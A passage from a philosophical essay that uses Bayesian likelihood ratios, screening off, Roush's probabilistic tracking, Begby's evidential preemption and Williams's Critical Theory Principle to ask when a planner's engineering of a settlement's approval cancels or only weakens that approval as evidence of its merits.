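If the outsider, too, knows only that a drug produced the approval, modalists and explanationists can agree that she should stop relying on it, because she has reason to think that it is insensitive and knows of no connection between it and the settlement's merits. Their advice differs only if she knows that approval and merits go together and that neither explains the other, and the explanationist does not count a shared cause as an explanatory connection. To know both of those things, she has to learn how the crates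 are packed from a source other than the survey, such as the contractor's packing list.

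## When design cancels the evidence and when it only weakens it

An outsider seldom sees a packing list. More often she has a survey in which nearly everyone approves and a rough idea of what the planner can do, and she wants to know how much the planner's ability weakens the survey as evidence. In some cases it cancels the evidence entirely, and probability theory has a name for these cases.

### Screening off

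The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a fall in air pressure that causes both a drop in a barometer's mercury and a storm. The fall in pressure screens off the mercury from the storm because a forecaster who knows that the pressure has fallen learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. If the barometer is broken and its mercury hasn't moved, a storm is just as likely.

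In symbols, C screens off A from B when

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

where the upright line means "given". As long as A is possible given C, this amounts to saying that P(B | A and C) = P(B | C). For the settlement, let G be the statement that it is good, A the statement that its inhabitants approve, and D what the outsider knows about the design. Then D screens off approval from merits if P(G | A and D) = P(G | D).

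Reichenbach required both the presence and the absence of a common cause to screen off its effects from each other. Unlike air pressure, the planner's drug screens them off only when it is present, because approval in a settlement without the drug is still evidence.

Bayes' theorem shows when screening off occurs. Taking D as known throughout, let *g* be the probability that the settlement is good before the outsider sees the survey. Let *a* be the probability of approval if the settlement is good, and *b* its probability if it is not. Then

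P(G | A) = *ag* / (*ag* + *b*(1 − *g*))

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel, and the right-hand side is *g*. Conversely, suppose the survey leaves the probability at *g*. Then *a* = *ag* + *b*(1 − *g*), so *a*(1 − *g*) = *b*(1 − *g*), and *a* equals *b*. Approval is therefore no evidence exactly when it is equally probable in good and bad conditions. The proof assumes only that approval is possible and that the outsider isn't already certain about the settlement.

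Approval doesn't have to be inevitable to be worthless as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, proves a similar result about people who share an expert's opinion. He calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of an expert if she is just as likely to follow the expert's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Whether she follows it 80 per cent of the time or only 40 per cent, her agreement tells someone who already knows the expert's opinion nothing more about whether it is true. Similarly, if the planner's propaganda wins people over four times in ten whether the settlement is good or bad, their approval is no better as evidence than if an infallible drug had produced it.

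In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement can add evidence if they chose their guru for her good record, because the size of her following is then a sign that she is reliable. But children in the settlement did not choose their schools, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

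### Wanting approval and being able to secure it

A planner can want approval very much without making *a* and *b* equal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies presumably wanted favourable conclusions but did not always get them.

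How strongly a company's favourable report suggests that a drug is good depends on which drugs got unfavourable reports. Suppose half the companies' drugs were poor, and all the unfavourable reports were about poor drugs. Then all the good drugs and 90 per cent of the poor ones got favourable reports, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.11. If good and poor drugs were equally likely to get an unfavourable report, the ratio would be 1. The percentages alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, and the two kinds of sponsor may also have studied different drugs.

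Approval can also be worthless as evidence when nobody tried to produce it. Suppose a natural mineral in a settlement's spring water makes people content however good or bad the place is, and no one has noticed. Their approval is no better as evidence than if a planner had drugged them. But a planner who wants approval and can only put up posters may barely change how likely people are to approve of a good settlement or a bad one.

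Premise (1) of the argument against engineered approval, that the designer aimed at approval, is therefore not enough to cancel the evidence. The evidence is cancelled only if the outsider knows that the designer could have secured approval equally well however good or bad the future was. Even then, if the designer only held that power in reserve, as with the locked store of drugs, the outsider can recover the evidence by confirming that it was never used.

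### Four cases

Suppose the outsider starts with a probability of 0.5 that the settlement is good, and that hearing about the planner does not change this. The table shows what she should conclude in four cases.

| What the outsider knows | Probability of approval if good | Probability of approval if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of good after approval | Probability of good if approval is absent |
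|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval, no engineering | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Complete engineering | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Incomplete engineering | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| An 80 per cent chance of complete engineering, otherwise none | 0.964 | 0.844 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Ordinary approval raises the outsider's probability that a settlement is good from 0.5 to 0.75, as it did for Cedar. Only complete engineering cancels this evidence. It makes approval slightly more common in good settlements and far more common in bad ones, so that approval is equally common in both and the outsider's probability stays at 0.5.

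Under incomplete engineering, one bad settlement in ten still fails to win approval, compared with one good settlement in fifty. On seeing approval, the outsider should therefore raise the probability that the settlement is good from 0.5 to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.45), or about 0.52. The planner has only weakened the evidence, though so little remains that the outsider could reasonably ignore it.

In the last case, the outsider doesn't know whether the planner has engineered approval. The probability of approval is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.964 in a good settlement and 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.844 in a bad one. Approval is more common where there is engineering, so seeing it should raise her probability of engineering from 80 to about 87 per cent. Averaging the answers from the first two rows, 0.5 and 0.75, with the updated weights gives 0.53. If she kept the original weights of 80 and 20 per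 cent, she would get 0.55, which is too high.

### When approval is absent

The last column of the table shows what happens if the survey does not find wide approval. Under incomplete engineering, this has a probability of 0.02 in a good settlement and 0.10 in a bad one, so the outsider should lower her probability that the settlement is good from 0.5 to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17. Approval would have raised her probability by only two percentage points, while its absence lowers it by 33.

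This lopsidedness follows from the rules of probability. Her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the survey, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Under incomplete engineering she has a 94 per cent chance of finding approval and a 6 per cent chance of not finding it, and 0.94 × 0.521 + 0.06 × 0.167 comes to 0.5. Because she is nearly sure to find approval, finding it can't change her probability much, but failing to find it can.

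When the engineering is complete, however, the absence of approval is not evidence either way. Suppose approval fails two times in a hundred because a pump breaks at the waterworks, and pumps break as often in good settlements as in bad ones. If the outsider sees no approval, the probability they give to the settlement being good should stay at 0.5.

She should also ask whether she would have heard about a bad result. A planner might publish surveys only when they find approval. If the outsider knows that the planner does this and that a survey took place, she can infer from silence that it didn't find approval, and lower her probability to 0.17. If she doesn't know whether there was a survey, silence is weaker evidence, and the planner has hidden the result she could have learned most from.

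### Insensitive approval that is still evidence

Approval is insensitive if people would still approve in the nearest bad settlement. The likelihood ratio depends on all possible bad settlements, weighted by their probability. Approval can therefore be insensitive and still be evidence of a settlement's merits, even after we take its design into account.

Suppose the settlement is good but could have been bad in ten equally likely ways. If we rank these from most to least similar to the actual settlement, the first four have increasingly corrupt courts, and the other six have hunger, epidemics or worse. The inhabitants are certain to approve if the settlement is good. They would also approve in the first four bad variants, because the planner can hide the corruption, but not in the other six. Their approval is insensitive because they would still approve in the nearest bad variant. But the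 probability that they approve is 1 if the settlement is good and 0.4 if it is bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, and the outsider should raise the probability that the settlement is good from 0.5 to 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

The converse case also needs ten equally likely good variants. The inhabitants approve in nine of them, including the actual one, but in the tenth a ship brings the drug late and they are too suspicious to approve of anything. In the nearest bad variant, a dry spring causes hunger that the drug can't overcome, and the inhabitants complain. In the other nine bad variants, the drug works and they approve. Their approval is sensitive, because they would not have approved in the nearest bad variant. But its probability is 0.9 whether or not the settlement is good, so the outsider learns nothing from it. If the ship were late in two of the good variants, approval would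 be slight evidence against the settlement, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9.

So neither property implies the other. This is a problem for Pollock's counterfactual account of undercutting defeaters, which he also gives in *Justification and Defeat*. In the first example, it is false that the inhabitants wouldn't approve unless the settlement were good, so on his account learning this undercuts the survey. But an outsider who knows this and the probabilities still has a decent reason to think the settlement is good. If her ratio was 3 before she learned about the planner, the news has weakened her evidence a little.

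The two properties are still connected if the nearest bad variant is likely. Suppose the inhabitants are certain to approve of a good settlement, and let *w* be the probability of the nearest bad variant, given that the settlement is bad. If approval is insensitive, the inhabitants would approve of that variant too, so the probability of approval in a bad settlement is at least *w* and the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*w*. With ten equally likely variants, the ratio can be as high as 10. But if the nearest variant is bribery, and it accounts for nine tenths of the probability of a bad settlement, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and an outsider who learns that people would overlook bribery can largely disregard the survey.

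If approval is sensitive, the probability of approval in a bad settlement is at most 1 − *w*, so the ratio is at least 1/(1 − *w*), which is more than 1. Sensitive approval can be worthless as evidence only if people might also have withheld it from a good settlement, which is why the second example had to include the late ship.

### Roush's probabilistic tracking

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has rebuilt Nozick's theory of knowledge using probabilities of this kind instead of counterfactuals. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, Roush (2020) explains part of the motivation with a factory example adapted from Jonathan Adler. One widget in a thousand is defective. Smith approves every widget without looking. Another worker, whom Roush calls New New Jones, doesn't know how rare defects are, so she starts with a 0.5 probability that any given widget is defective, but she uses a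 detector that is wrong one time in a thousand.

Smith and New New Jones can both be 99.9 per cent confident that a widget they approve is sound. But Smith would approve a widget whether it was sound or defective, so his approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, compared with 0.999/0.001, or 999, for hers. His confidence comes entirely from what he already knew about the factory. If half the widgets in an unusual batch of 10,000 are defective, Smith will misjudge 5,000 of them, and New New Jones will probably misjudge 10.

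If planners everywhere had engineered approval completely, a guidebook that recommended every settlement with a contented population would have Smith's problem. It would seldom be wrong as long as nearly all settlements were good, but it would go on recommending them all if they got worse.

Roush had set out her theory of knowledge in an earlier book. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of the book of that name, gives her definition. A person knows *p* by tracking if *p* is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold:

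1. The probability that she believes *p*, given that *p* is true, is more than 0.95.
2. The probability that she does not believe *p*, given that *p* is false, is more than 0.95.

The first condition replaces adherence and the second replaces sensitivity. A belief that meets both has a likelihood ratio of more than 0.95/0.05, or 19. Roush calculates that raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.95 takes a ratio of 19.

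Even ordinary approval fails both conditions, with values of 0.90 and 0.70. Incompletely engineered approval meets the first, at 0.98, but fails the second badly, at 0.10. So approval can be useful evidence without meeting Roush's standard for knowledge.

Her second condition avoids some of the trouble with sensitivity. If people would overlook only the nearest of a hundred equally likely bad variants, their approval is insensitive, but the probability that they would not approve of a bad settlement is 0.99. The corresponding probability for Ernie's belief about his bag of rubbish is also high, at 0.98, because he did not believe a bag had reached the basement on fifty of the fifty-one evenings when none had.

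But this result depends on counting the evenings when he stayed away from the chute. If we count only the evenings when he dropped a bag, he would always believe it had arrived, even when it had snagged. Arló-Costa raises the general problem that to apply Roush's conditions, we have to choose which probabilities to use. He thinks this brings back, in another form, Nozick's difficulty about which worlds count as similar.

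He also complains that Roush never settles *whose* probabilities they are. In an example from Goldman, Sam sees Judy across the street and correctly takes her for Judy, unaware that she has a twin, Trudy, who might easily have been there instead. An observer who knows about Trudy will put the probability that Sam is wrong higher than Sam does. Roush recognises that her definition leads to incoherence if people apply it to themselves using their own subjective probabilities. For the survey, the natural choice is the outsider's probabilities, given what she knows about the planner. Two outsiders who know different things can then reasonably disagree about the same approval's strength as evidence.

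Arló-Costa also objects that the second condition is undefined if *p* has no chance of being false. An outsider who is completely certain that Birch's treaty will keep it good can't calculate the probability of approval given that Birch is bad, although she can still ask what people would have thought if the treaty had failed. Arló-Costa thinks a more sophisticated theory of conditional probability could fix this.

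Arló-Costa is less optimistic about Roush's treatment of inference. On Nozick's theory, a person can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the second. Roush tried to avoid this by adding that people also know what they properly infer from other things they know. Arló-Costa argues that this doesn't work, partly because of how she defines belief. For her, someone believes *p* if they would bet at least 19 times as much on *p* as against it, which for a consistent bettor means being at least 95 per cent confident. But an inhabitant could be 95 per cent confident that the courts are honest and 95 per cent confident that the hospital is good, yet only 90 per cent confident of both, so she would believe each claim without believing that both are true.

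In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey agrees with Anthony Brueckner that Roush's theory also permits bootstrapping, which means using a source's own reports to show that the source is reliable. A driver who never checks her fuel tank might look at the gauge every day, conclude each time that the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and then infer from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Roush denies that her theory permits this. Whoever is right, an outsider would make the same mistake if she concluded from the survey that the settlement was good and then cited its goodness as proof that its inhabitants were good judges.

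Arló-Costa's most basic objection is that conditional probabilities don't obey the same logic as counterfactuals, so replacing one with the other is "tantamount to a change of theme". That may be a serious objection to a theory meant to improve on Nozick's account of knowledge. It matters less to the outsider, who wants to know how far the survey should change her mind, because the likelihood ratio measures that directly.

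### How many people approve

So far the survey has had only two possible results, but an outsider can usually find out how many people dissent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that unanimous approval is not always the best evidence.

In one thought experiment, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay but not in Italian clay. The test is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. The first few positive results make a British origin more probable. After five in a row, the probability starts to fall, because such a long run suggests that the maker added the element, and it eventually returns to 50 per cent.

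The same thing happens when witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues start from an even chance of guilt and find that if there is a 1 per cent risk that the line-up is badly biased, no number of agreeing witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime. The court had 23 judges for such cases, and in the line-up model 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt scarcely better than chance.

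Suppose an outsider questions twenty inhabitants separately. Without engineering, each has a 0.8 probability of approving if the settlement is good and 0.4 if it is not, independently of the others. With engineering, each has a 0.98 probability of approving either way. She starts with a probability of 0.5 that the settlement is good and 0.1 that the planner has engineered approval.

| Dissenters among the twenty | Probability of engineering | Probability that the settlement is good |
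|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 4 | less than 0.01 | more than 0.99 |
| 7 | less than 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 8 | less than 0.01 | 0.38 |

If all twenty people approve, she should be almost sure that the approval is engineered, and she has learned very little about the settlement. If two dissent, engineering is unlikely, so she can count the other eighteen answers as evidence for the settlement. If eight dissent, the dissent itself is evidence against the settlement.

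This is consistent with the earlier result, in which absent approval was bad news, because the outsider in that case already knew what the planner had done, and dissent could only be evidence about whether the future was good. When she doesn't know what the planner has done, a little dissent is also a sign that people are free to disagree. A planner who understood this could hire a few dissenters, so the outsider should find out who the dissenters are.

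Asking more people can also help when engineering is incomplete. Gunn and colleagues note that if the test still discriminated slightly between contaminated pots, confidence would fall towards 50 per cent and then rise again as results accumulated. Suppose each drugged inhabitant has a 0.98 probability of approving of a good settlement and a 0.90 probability of approving of a bad one. If their answers are independent given whether the settlement is good or bad, the likelihood ratios multiply. Thirteen unanimous approvals then have a combined ratio of about 3, the same as the ordinary survey, and fifty have a ratio of about 71.

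The answers may not be independent, though. The 0.90 might instead be the chance that a shipment of the drug is strong enough to make everyone in a bad settlement approve. Then they would all give the same answer, and the outsider would learn no more from fifty people than from one.

### How warmly they approve

She can also ask how strongly people approve. Suppose the drug usually makes people at least mildly content, but they are seldom enthusiastic unless life is good. The table splits the approval in the incomplete-engineering case by strength, again starting from 0.5.

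| Result of the survey | Probability if good | Probability if not | Probability that the settlement is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic approval | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Lukewarm approval | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| No wide approval | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Lukewarm approval is evidence against the settlement, because a good settlement would probably have produced enthusiasm. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) analyses a related effect, in which additional evidence for a hypothesis makes it less probable because stronger evidence would have been easy to get. In cases like these, the rules of probability require people to become less convinced of a claim when they hear a weak argument for it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes do this, and have explained it as an error.

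If the survey asks only whether people approve, enthusiastic and lukewarm answers count the same, and the outsider is back at 0.52.

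## What changes when the designer wants approval

A natural mineral in the spring water can make approval as worthless to an outsider as a planner's drug can. But if the spring dries up, the mineral's effect ends and people may start to notice what is wrong with the courts. A planner who wants approval would try to prevent this by ordering more of the drug when it runs out and closing the newspaper until it arrives.

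### Making up for obstacles

Suppose the mineral fails to reach people in one bad settlement in five. The planner has three methods (the drug, the newspaper and the schools), each of which also fails one time in five, and she turns to the next whenever one fails. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in only one bad settlement in 125. Assume that people always approve of a good settlement. The likelihood ratio for approval is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, with the mineral, but only 1/0.992, or about 1.01, with the planner. (A dock strike that stopped both the drug and the newsprint would help the outsider, because the failures would no longer be independent.)

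Bad conditions are also an obstacle to approval, and the planner makes up for them too. On the earlier scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more is good, let people approve of any settlement that they rate at 55 or above. In one settlement, a habit of loyalty adds 20 points to everyone's rating. In another, a planner can add up to 20 points, but she adds only as many as it takes to reach 55. Both populations approve of anything with a true score of 35 or more, so a survey that asks only whether they approve is equally informative in both places. Their ratings are different:

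| True score | Rating with the habit | Rating with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 55 |
| 50 | 70 | 55 |
| 70 | 90 | 70 |

An outsider who knows about the habit can subtract 20 to recover the true score. She can't do this with the planner's ratings, because the planner has given every settlement between 35 and 55 the same one. Heating a house is similar. With a heater that runs at a constant rate, the rooms get colder when the weather does. A thermostat keeps them at 20 degrees, so someone indoors would learn more about the weather from the fuel bill than from the thermometer.

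Unplanned causes can also make up for obstacles to approval to some extent. People get used to hardship, and natural selection can restore a trait that has become rare if it helps people have children. But habit works slowly and doesn't try another method when it fails, and evolution could not have prepared anyone for a new event like this year's bribery scandal. Other processes respond to discontent even though nobody is seeking approval. If unhappy settlers leave on the monthly boat and new ones replace them, the population will end up fairly content. So the outsider loses evidence because something makes up for bad conditions, and the planner's wish for approval is a good reason to expect that something will.

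### Answering doubts before they arise

A planner can also deal with obstacles before they appear. If she expects travellers to tell her people that the judges take bribes, she can put a sentence in the schoolbooks: "Visitors will tell you that our judges are corrupt, but our courts are honest."

In *Evidential Preemption*, Begby (2021) examines cases where a speaker asserts something and also warns her listener that he will meet apparently contrary evidence, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that she has already taken it into account. Begby thinks such warnings can inoculate an audience against later evidence, which makes possible a kind of manipulation he calls "epistemic grooming". He also thinks they have good uses, since people with limited time and knowledge sometimes need a guide through complicated evidence.

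More surprisingly, Begby argues that it can be rational to heed the warning. In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) sets out Begby's two arguments before criticising them. The first is that whatever justifies trusting a speaker's claim also justifies trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence for it. A pupil who reasonably believes her teacher about the courts should therefore also believe her teacher about the visitors. The second is that unexpected evidence tends to change people's minds more than expected evidence, and the warning leads the pupil to expect the visitors' accusation.

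The second argument depends on why the pupil expects the accusation. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the courts are honest. Before the warning, she thinks a visitor would call the judges corrupt with probability 0.6 if they were corrupt and 0.1 if they were honest. Hearing the accusation would then reduce her confidence to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06), or 60 per cent. If the teacher persuades her that visitors would make the accusation with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, hearing it leaves her at 90 per cent. The planner has used an undercutting defeater against the visitors' testimony, just as news of the drug undercuts the survey.

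Butzer denies that the warning itself gives a listener reason to discount later disagreement. In one of his examples, a man asks a stranger for the time, and she replies that it is 2 p.m. but that others may tell him it is 4 p.m. He should now be less sure that it is 2 p.m., because she has told him that people disagree. If a well-qualified law professor's warning seems to work better, that is because her listener knows she is an expert and would have discounted most later disagreement anyway. But if she warns him that *other law professors* will disagree, he should take their disagreement seriously.

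Butzer concludes that a warning changes only the time at which the listener should take the disagreement into account. He and Begby agree that the pupil doesn't need to change her mind much when a visitor makes the accusation. Butzer thinks this is because she should already have become less confident when the teacher warned her about it.

Begby and Butzer also disagree about a case from Thomas Kelly, another critic of Begby. Two experts, Smith and Jones, are each ready to warn a listener against the other, and a coin toss decides which one he meets first. Kelly thinks it would be irrational for the listener to side with whoever spoke first. Begby accepts this but insists that a warning can work if the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Butzer replies that even then Jones's disagreement should count for something, though perhaps not much.

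The settlement resembles this last case more than the coin toss. The planner runs the schools, so her pupils always hear her side first, and they know her teachers far better than they know any visitor. Begby distinguishes warnings that only mention the other side from warnings that discredit it. Butzer discusses only the first kind, but the planner can use both. If the schoolbook also says that a rival town pays the visitors to lie, the pupil has a specific reason to distrust them.

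If Begby is right, inhabitants who dismiss the visitors may be reasoning well. He defends a similar view of prejudice in *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post about his book. What people hear from their families and schools is evidence, so someone who grows up hearing falsehoods presented as basic truths may be justified in believing them. An outsider therefore can't expect to recognise engineered approval by looking for poor reasoning.

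She can assess the survey without settling the dispute. If the warning keeps people approving after they have heard about the bribes, it makes approval more likely in a bad settlement, whether or not it should have persuaded them. But the dispute may affect whom she should talk to. If Butzer is right, the most careful pupils will have lost some confidence when they read the schoolbook, and she could learn something by asking them about it.

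### Earning approval or manufacturing it

A planner who wants approval also has a reason to make life good, because people are more likely to approve of a good life. She can win approval by appointing honest judges or by closing the newspaper, and her choice may depend on which is easier.

A hypothetical planner wants people to approve of a settlement. She can earn their approval by making the settlement good, or manufacture it by leaving the settlement bad and persuading them that it is good. Both methods always work and she doesn't care which she uses, so she picks whichever takes less effort. The effort needed to earn approval varies from place to place with the soil, the climate and the supply of honest judges, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The effort needed to manufacture approval is the same everywhere.

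If manufacturing approval costs 8, the planner earns it wherever earning it costs less than 8, which is true in 80 per cent of places. So 80 per cent of approved settlements are good. If manufacturing approval costs only 2, that share falls to 20 per cent. In general, if manufacturing approval costs *m*, the probability that an approved settlement is good is *m*/10.

The planner wants approval equally strongly in both cases, and people approve in both. An outsider who knows that manufacturing approval costs 8 should be 80 per cent confident that the settlement is good, both before and after she sees the survey. Once she knows that cost, approval is no further evidence of the settlement's merits, because it is certain whether the settlement is good or bad, which makes its likelihood ratio one.

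That cost can be strong evidence. Suppose half of all settlements have a free press, which makes manufacturing approval cost 8, and half have a state newspaper, which makes it cost 2. An outsider who doesn't know which kind of settlement she is looking at should be 50 per cent confident that it is good. If she learns that it has a free press, her confidence should rise to 80 per cent. The press can be informative even if she never reads it, because it makes deceiving people more expensive than governing them well.

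The sensitivity condition does not capture this difference. In the model, a settlement fails to be good only if earning approval would be too hard, and in that case the planner manufactures approval. So even where she governs well, people would still have approved if the settlement had not been good. Their approval is insensitive under both a free press and a state newspaper, though an outsider should be much more confident that the settlement is good under the free press.

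Some of the model's assumptions are crude. A planner who manufactures approval may have inherited a good settlement. If one in ten manufactured approvals is for a good settlement, the figures rise from 80 and 20 per cent to 82 and 28 per cent, but the survey still adds no information. Earned approval may also be for a settlement that is less than good, since people might be satisfied with pleasant weather and cheap food. In that case the planner would have to do less to earn approval, and the outsider would need to find out what the people living there would accept.

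### When manufacture fails

The survey becomes evidence again if manufacture sometimes fails. Suppose the planner has only one chance to win people over, earning approval always works, and manufacture fails one time in four. (For simplicity, she ignores this risk when she compares costs.)

| Cost of manufacture | Probability of good before the survey | After approval, if manufacture always works | After approval, if manufacture fails one time in four |
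|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Approval is now certain in a good settlement and has a probability of 0.75 in a bad one, so it is modest evidence that the settlement is good, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in every row. If approval is absent, the outsider can be certain the settlement is bad, because in this model approval is absent only when an attempt to manufacture it fails.

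A determined planner can cancel this evidence by trying again. Suppose each attempt to manufacture approval costs 2 and works half the time, and she can repeat it until it works. She will need two attempts on average, so manufacturing approval has an expected cost of 4, and she will earn it instead whenever that costs less. The probability that the settlement is good is then 0.4 rather than 0.2. But she always gets approval eventually, so the survey is again no evidence that the settlement is good.

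An outsider who learns how many attempts the planner made can judge the settlement better than one who sees only the final survey. A single failed campaign would show that the planner had chosen to manufacture approval, and therefore that the settlement was bad, whatever later surveys found.

### What the decision to engineer reveals

In this model, any evidence that approval was engineered proves the settlement is bad. In practice, planners of good settlements sometimes engineer approval too, because they are nervous or want to be popular. Suppose 20 per cent of planners in good settlements do so, and 60 per cent in bad ones. An outsider who starts with a 0.5 probability that the settlement is good should lower it to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or 0.25, if she learns that the planner engineered approval. If she learns that the planner did not, she should raise it to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or about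 0.67.

Learning that approval was engineered can therefore lower confidence in the settlement in two ways. Suppose the outsider saw the survey first, didn't suspect anything, and moved from 0.5 to 0.75. She then learns that the planner had engineered approval completely. She should first return to 0.5, because the survey was no evidence, and then go down to 0.25, because the planner's decision to engineer approval is itself evidence against the settlement.

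A planner's decision to use the drug isn't always evidence that the settlement is bad. The decision probably reveals little if she loads the drug onto the first ship, before anyone can tell how the settlement will turn out, or if the law requires every planner to use it. If only thriving settlements can afford the drug, the percentages might be reversed, with 60 percent of good settlements using it and 20 percent of bad ones. The outsider should then raise the probability that the settlement is good from 0.5 to 0.75. A planner also acts on what she believes, so if her officials hide the bribes from her, she may see no need for the drug in a settlement that is full of corruption.

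How much engineering the planner does can be more informative than whether she does any. In the ratings example, every settlement with a true score between 35 and 55 ended up at 55. But if she had to add 15 points to reach 55, the true score was 40. Her accounts, like the fuel bill, record how much engineering she did, which the ratings don't show, so she has a reason to keep the accounts secret.

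### Williams's principle

A simpler rule would be to ignore acceptance whenever those in power produced it. This resembles Bernard Williams's Critical Theory Principle, which he develops in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. He imagines a society where one party has more power than another, and a story is supposed to justify this. If the weaker party accepts the story basically because of the stronger party's power, Williams holds that their acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate, and that the arrangement is to that extent unjust.

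This principle is easy to apply to a planner who uses drugs and controls the newspaper. Williams mentions *Brave New World* and *1984*, where rulers deliberately manage people's beliefs, but he was more interested in societies where nobody intends any manipulation and the powerful believe the story themselves. Showing that power caused the belief is much harder in those societies. It isn't enough to show that the belief serves the powerful, as ideology does, because one can't simply assume that a society works as it does *in order to* benefit them.

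He also concedes that a belief is not discredited just because someone's power caused it. Children often go to school under compulsion, and a good teacher persuades them by partly non-rational means, yet much of what they learn is true. So he asks instead whether the believers would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

Williams imagines people who begin by believing that their society is basically just. They realise that they believe this only because certain instructors taught them to. Then they notice that the instructors have the authority to teach it only if the society really is just. Finally, they see that there are good explanations of why the instructors teach it that don't imply that it is true. At that point, Williams thinks, they have no reason to accept what the instructors say.

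Williams contrasts this with mathematics. He sees no obvious reason why people would teach mathematics unless there was a good chance that it was true, and he says the lessons suggest other ways of finding out whether it is. The first point implies that teachers would probably not be teaching a theorem if it were false. Williams states his principle in terms of who caused the belief, but this part of his argument for it is close to the comparison the outsider makes when she assesses the survey.

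The answer to his question also depends on what else people believe while they reflect. Williams notes that almost anything will pass the test if they keep all their present beliefs, and that the test adds little if they replace them all with an outsider's. He therefore imagines people starting with their own beliefs and criticising those beliefs step by step. A planner who had read Begby could try to prevent this by adding another sentence to the schoolbook: "Some people will say that you believe this only because we taught you."

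### Epistemic readings

Aytac interprets Williams's principle as an epistemic test that rules out one kind of circular reasoning. If people trust their rulers only because the rulers trained them to, they are using a source to confirm its own reliability, like a driver who checks her fuel gauge against its own readings. He argues that people can make this mistake even when their rulers do not dominate them.

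In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders. This gives the insiders a strong sense of shared identity with her, which biases them into accepting her justification for her power. Her power has produced their acceptance, so the acceptance fails Williams's test. But she exercised that power over the outsiders, and she may share the insiders' bias. Aytac concludes that the test doesn't reliably detect domination, which is what Williams wanted it to do. He suggests discounting acceptance only if power produced it *and* someone exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept.

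The revision may make the principle a better test of domination but would make it a worse test of evidence. If the insiders would have accepted any ruler who shared their identity, however badly she governed, their acceptance is no evidence of how well she governs, whether she exercised power over them or over their neighbours.

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, also gives the principle an epistemic basis. He thinks a culture's support for a hierarchy should not be a product of that hierarchy, because the powerful would then be judging their own affairs. A child's belief that "father knows best" is unreliable if it is the product of a family in which the father rules. Rossi says the problem doesn't have to be unfairness, since it would be reckless to expect people to judge themselves accurately. This is closer to the outsider's concern, although Rossi wants to decide when people's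 belief in a government's legitimacy is justified, while she wants to know whether the settlement is good.

Williams thought that offering an acceptable justification distinguishes political rule from mere force. In a reply to Glen Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, Favara quotes Newey's conclusion that justification can't mark this distinction, because people in political life constantly dispute whether the justifications on offer really legitimate anything, and never finally decide. This doesn't directly affect the case against engineered approval, which doesn't depend on distinguishing politics from force. But if Newey is right that such disputes are a normal part of politics, an outsider should be suspicious of a settlement where nobody ever disputes the justification.

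### Who produced it, or what would have happened otherwise

A rule based on who produced acceptance can give a different result from a rule based on what would have happened otherwise. In a hypothetical example, three settlements, Elm, Fir and Hazel, are all good, and all their inhabitants approve of them.

In Elm, the planner uses compulsory lessons to make people approve, and without the lessons they would approve of nothing. But a neighbouring federation, which she can't influence, permits the lessons only while its inspectors find the settlement good. Fir has no planner, and a mineral in the spring water makes people approve of wherever they live. In Hazel, people approve because the planner governs well, but she keeps a drug in a locked store in case they stop.

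| Settlement | Did a planner's power produce the approval? | Would people have approved if the settlement had not been good? | Would they give up their approval if they understood how it arose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | Yes | No | No |
| Fir | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hazel | No | Yes | No |

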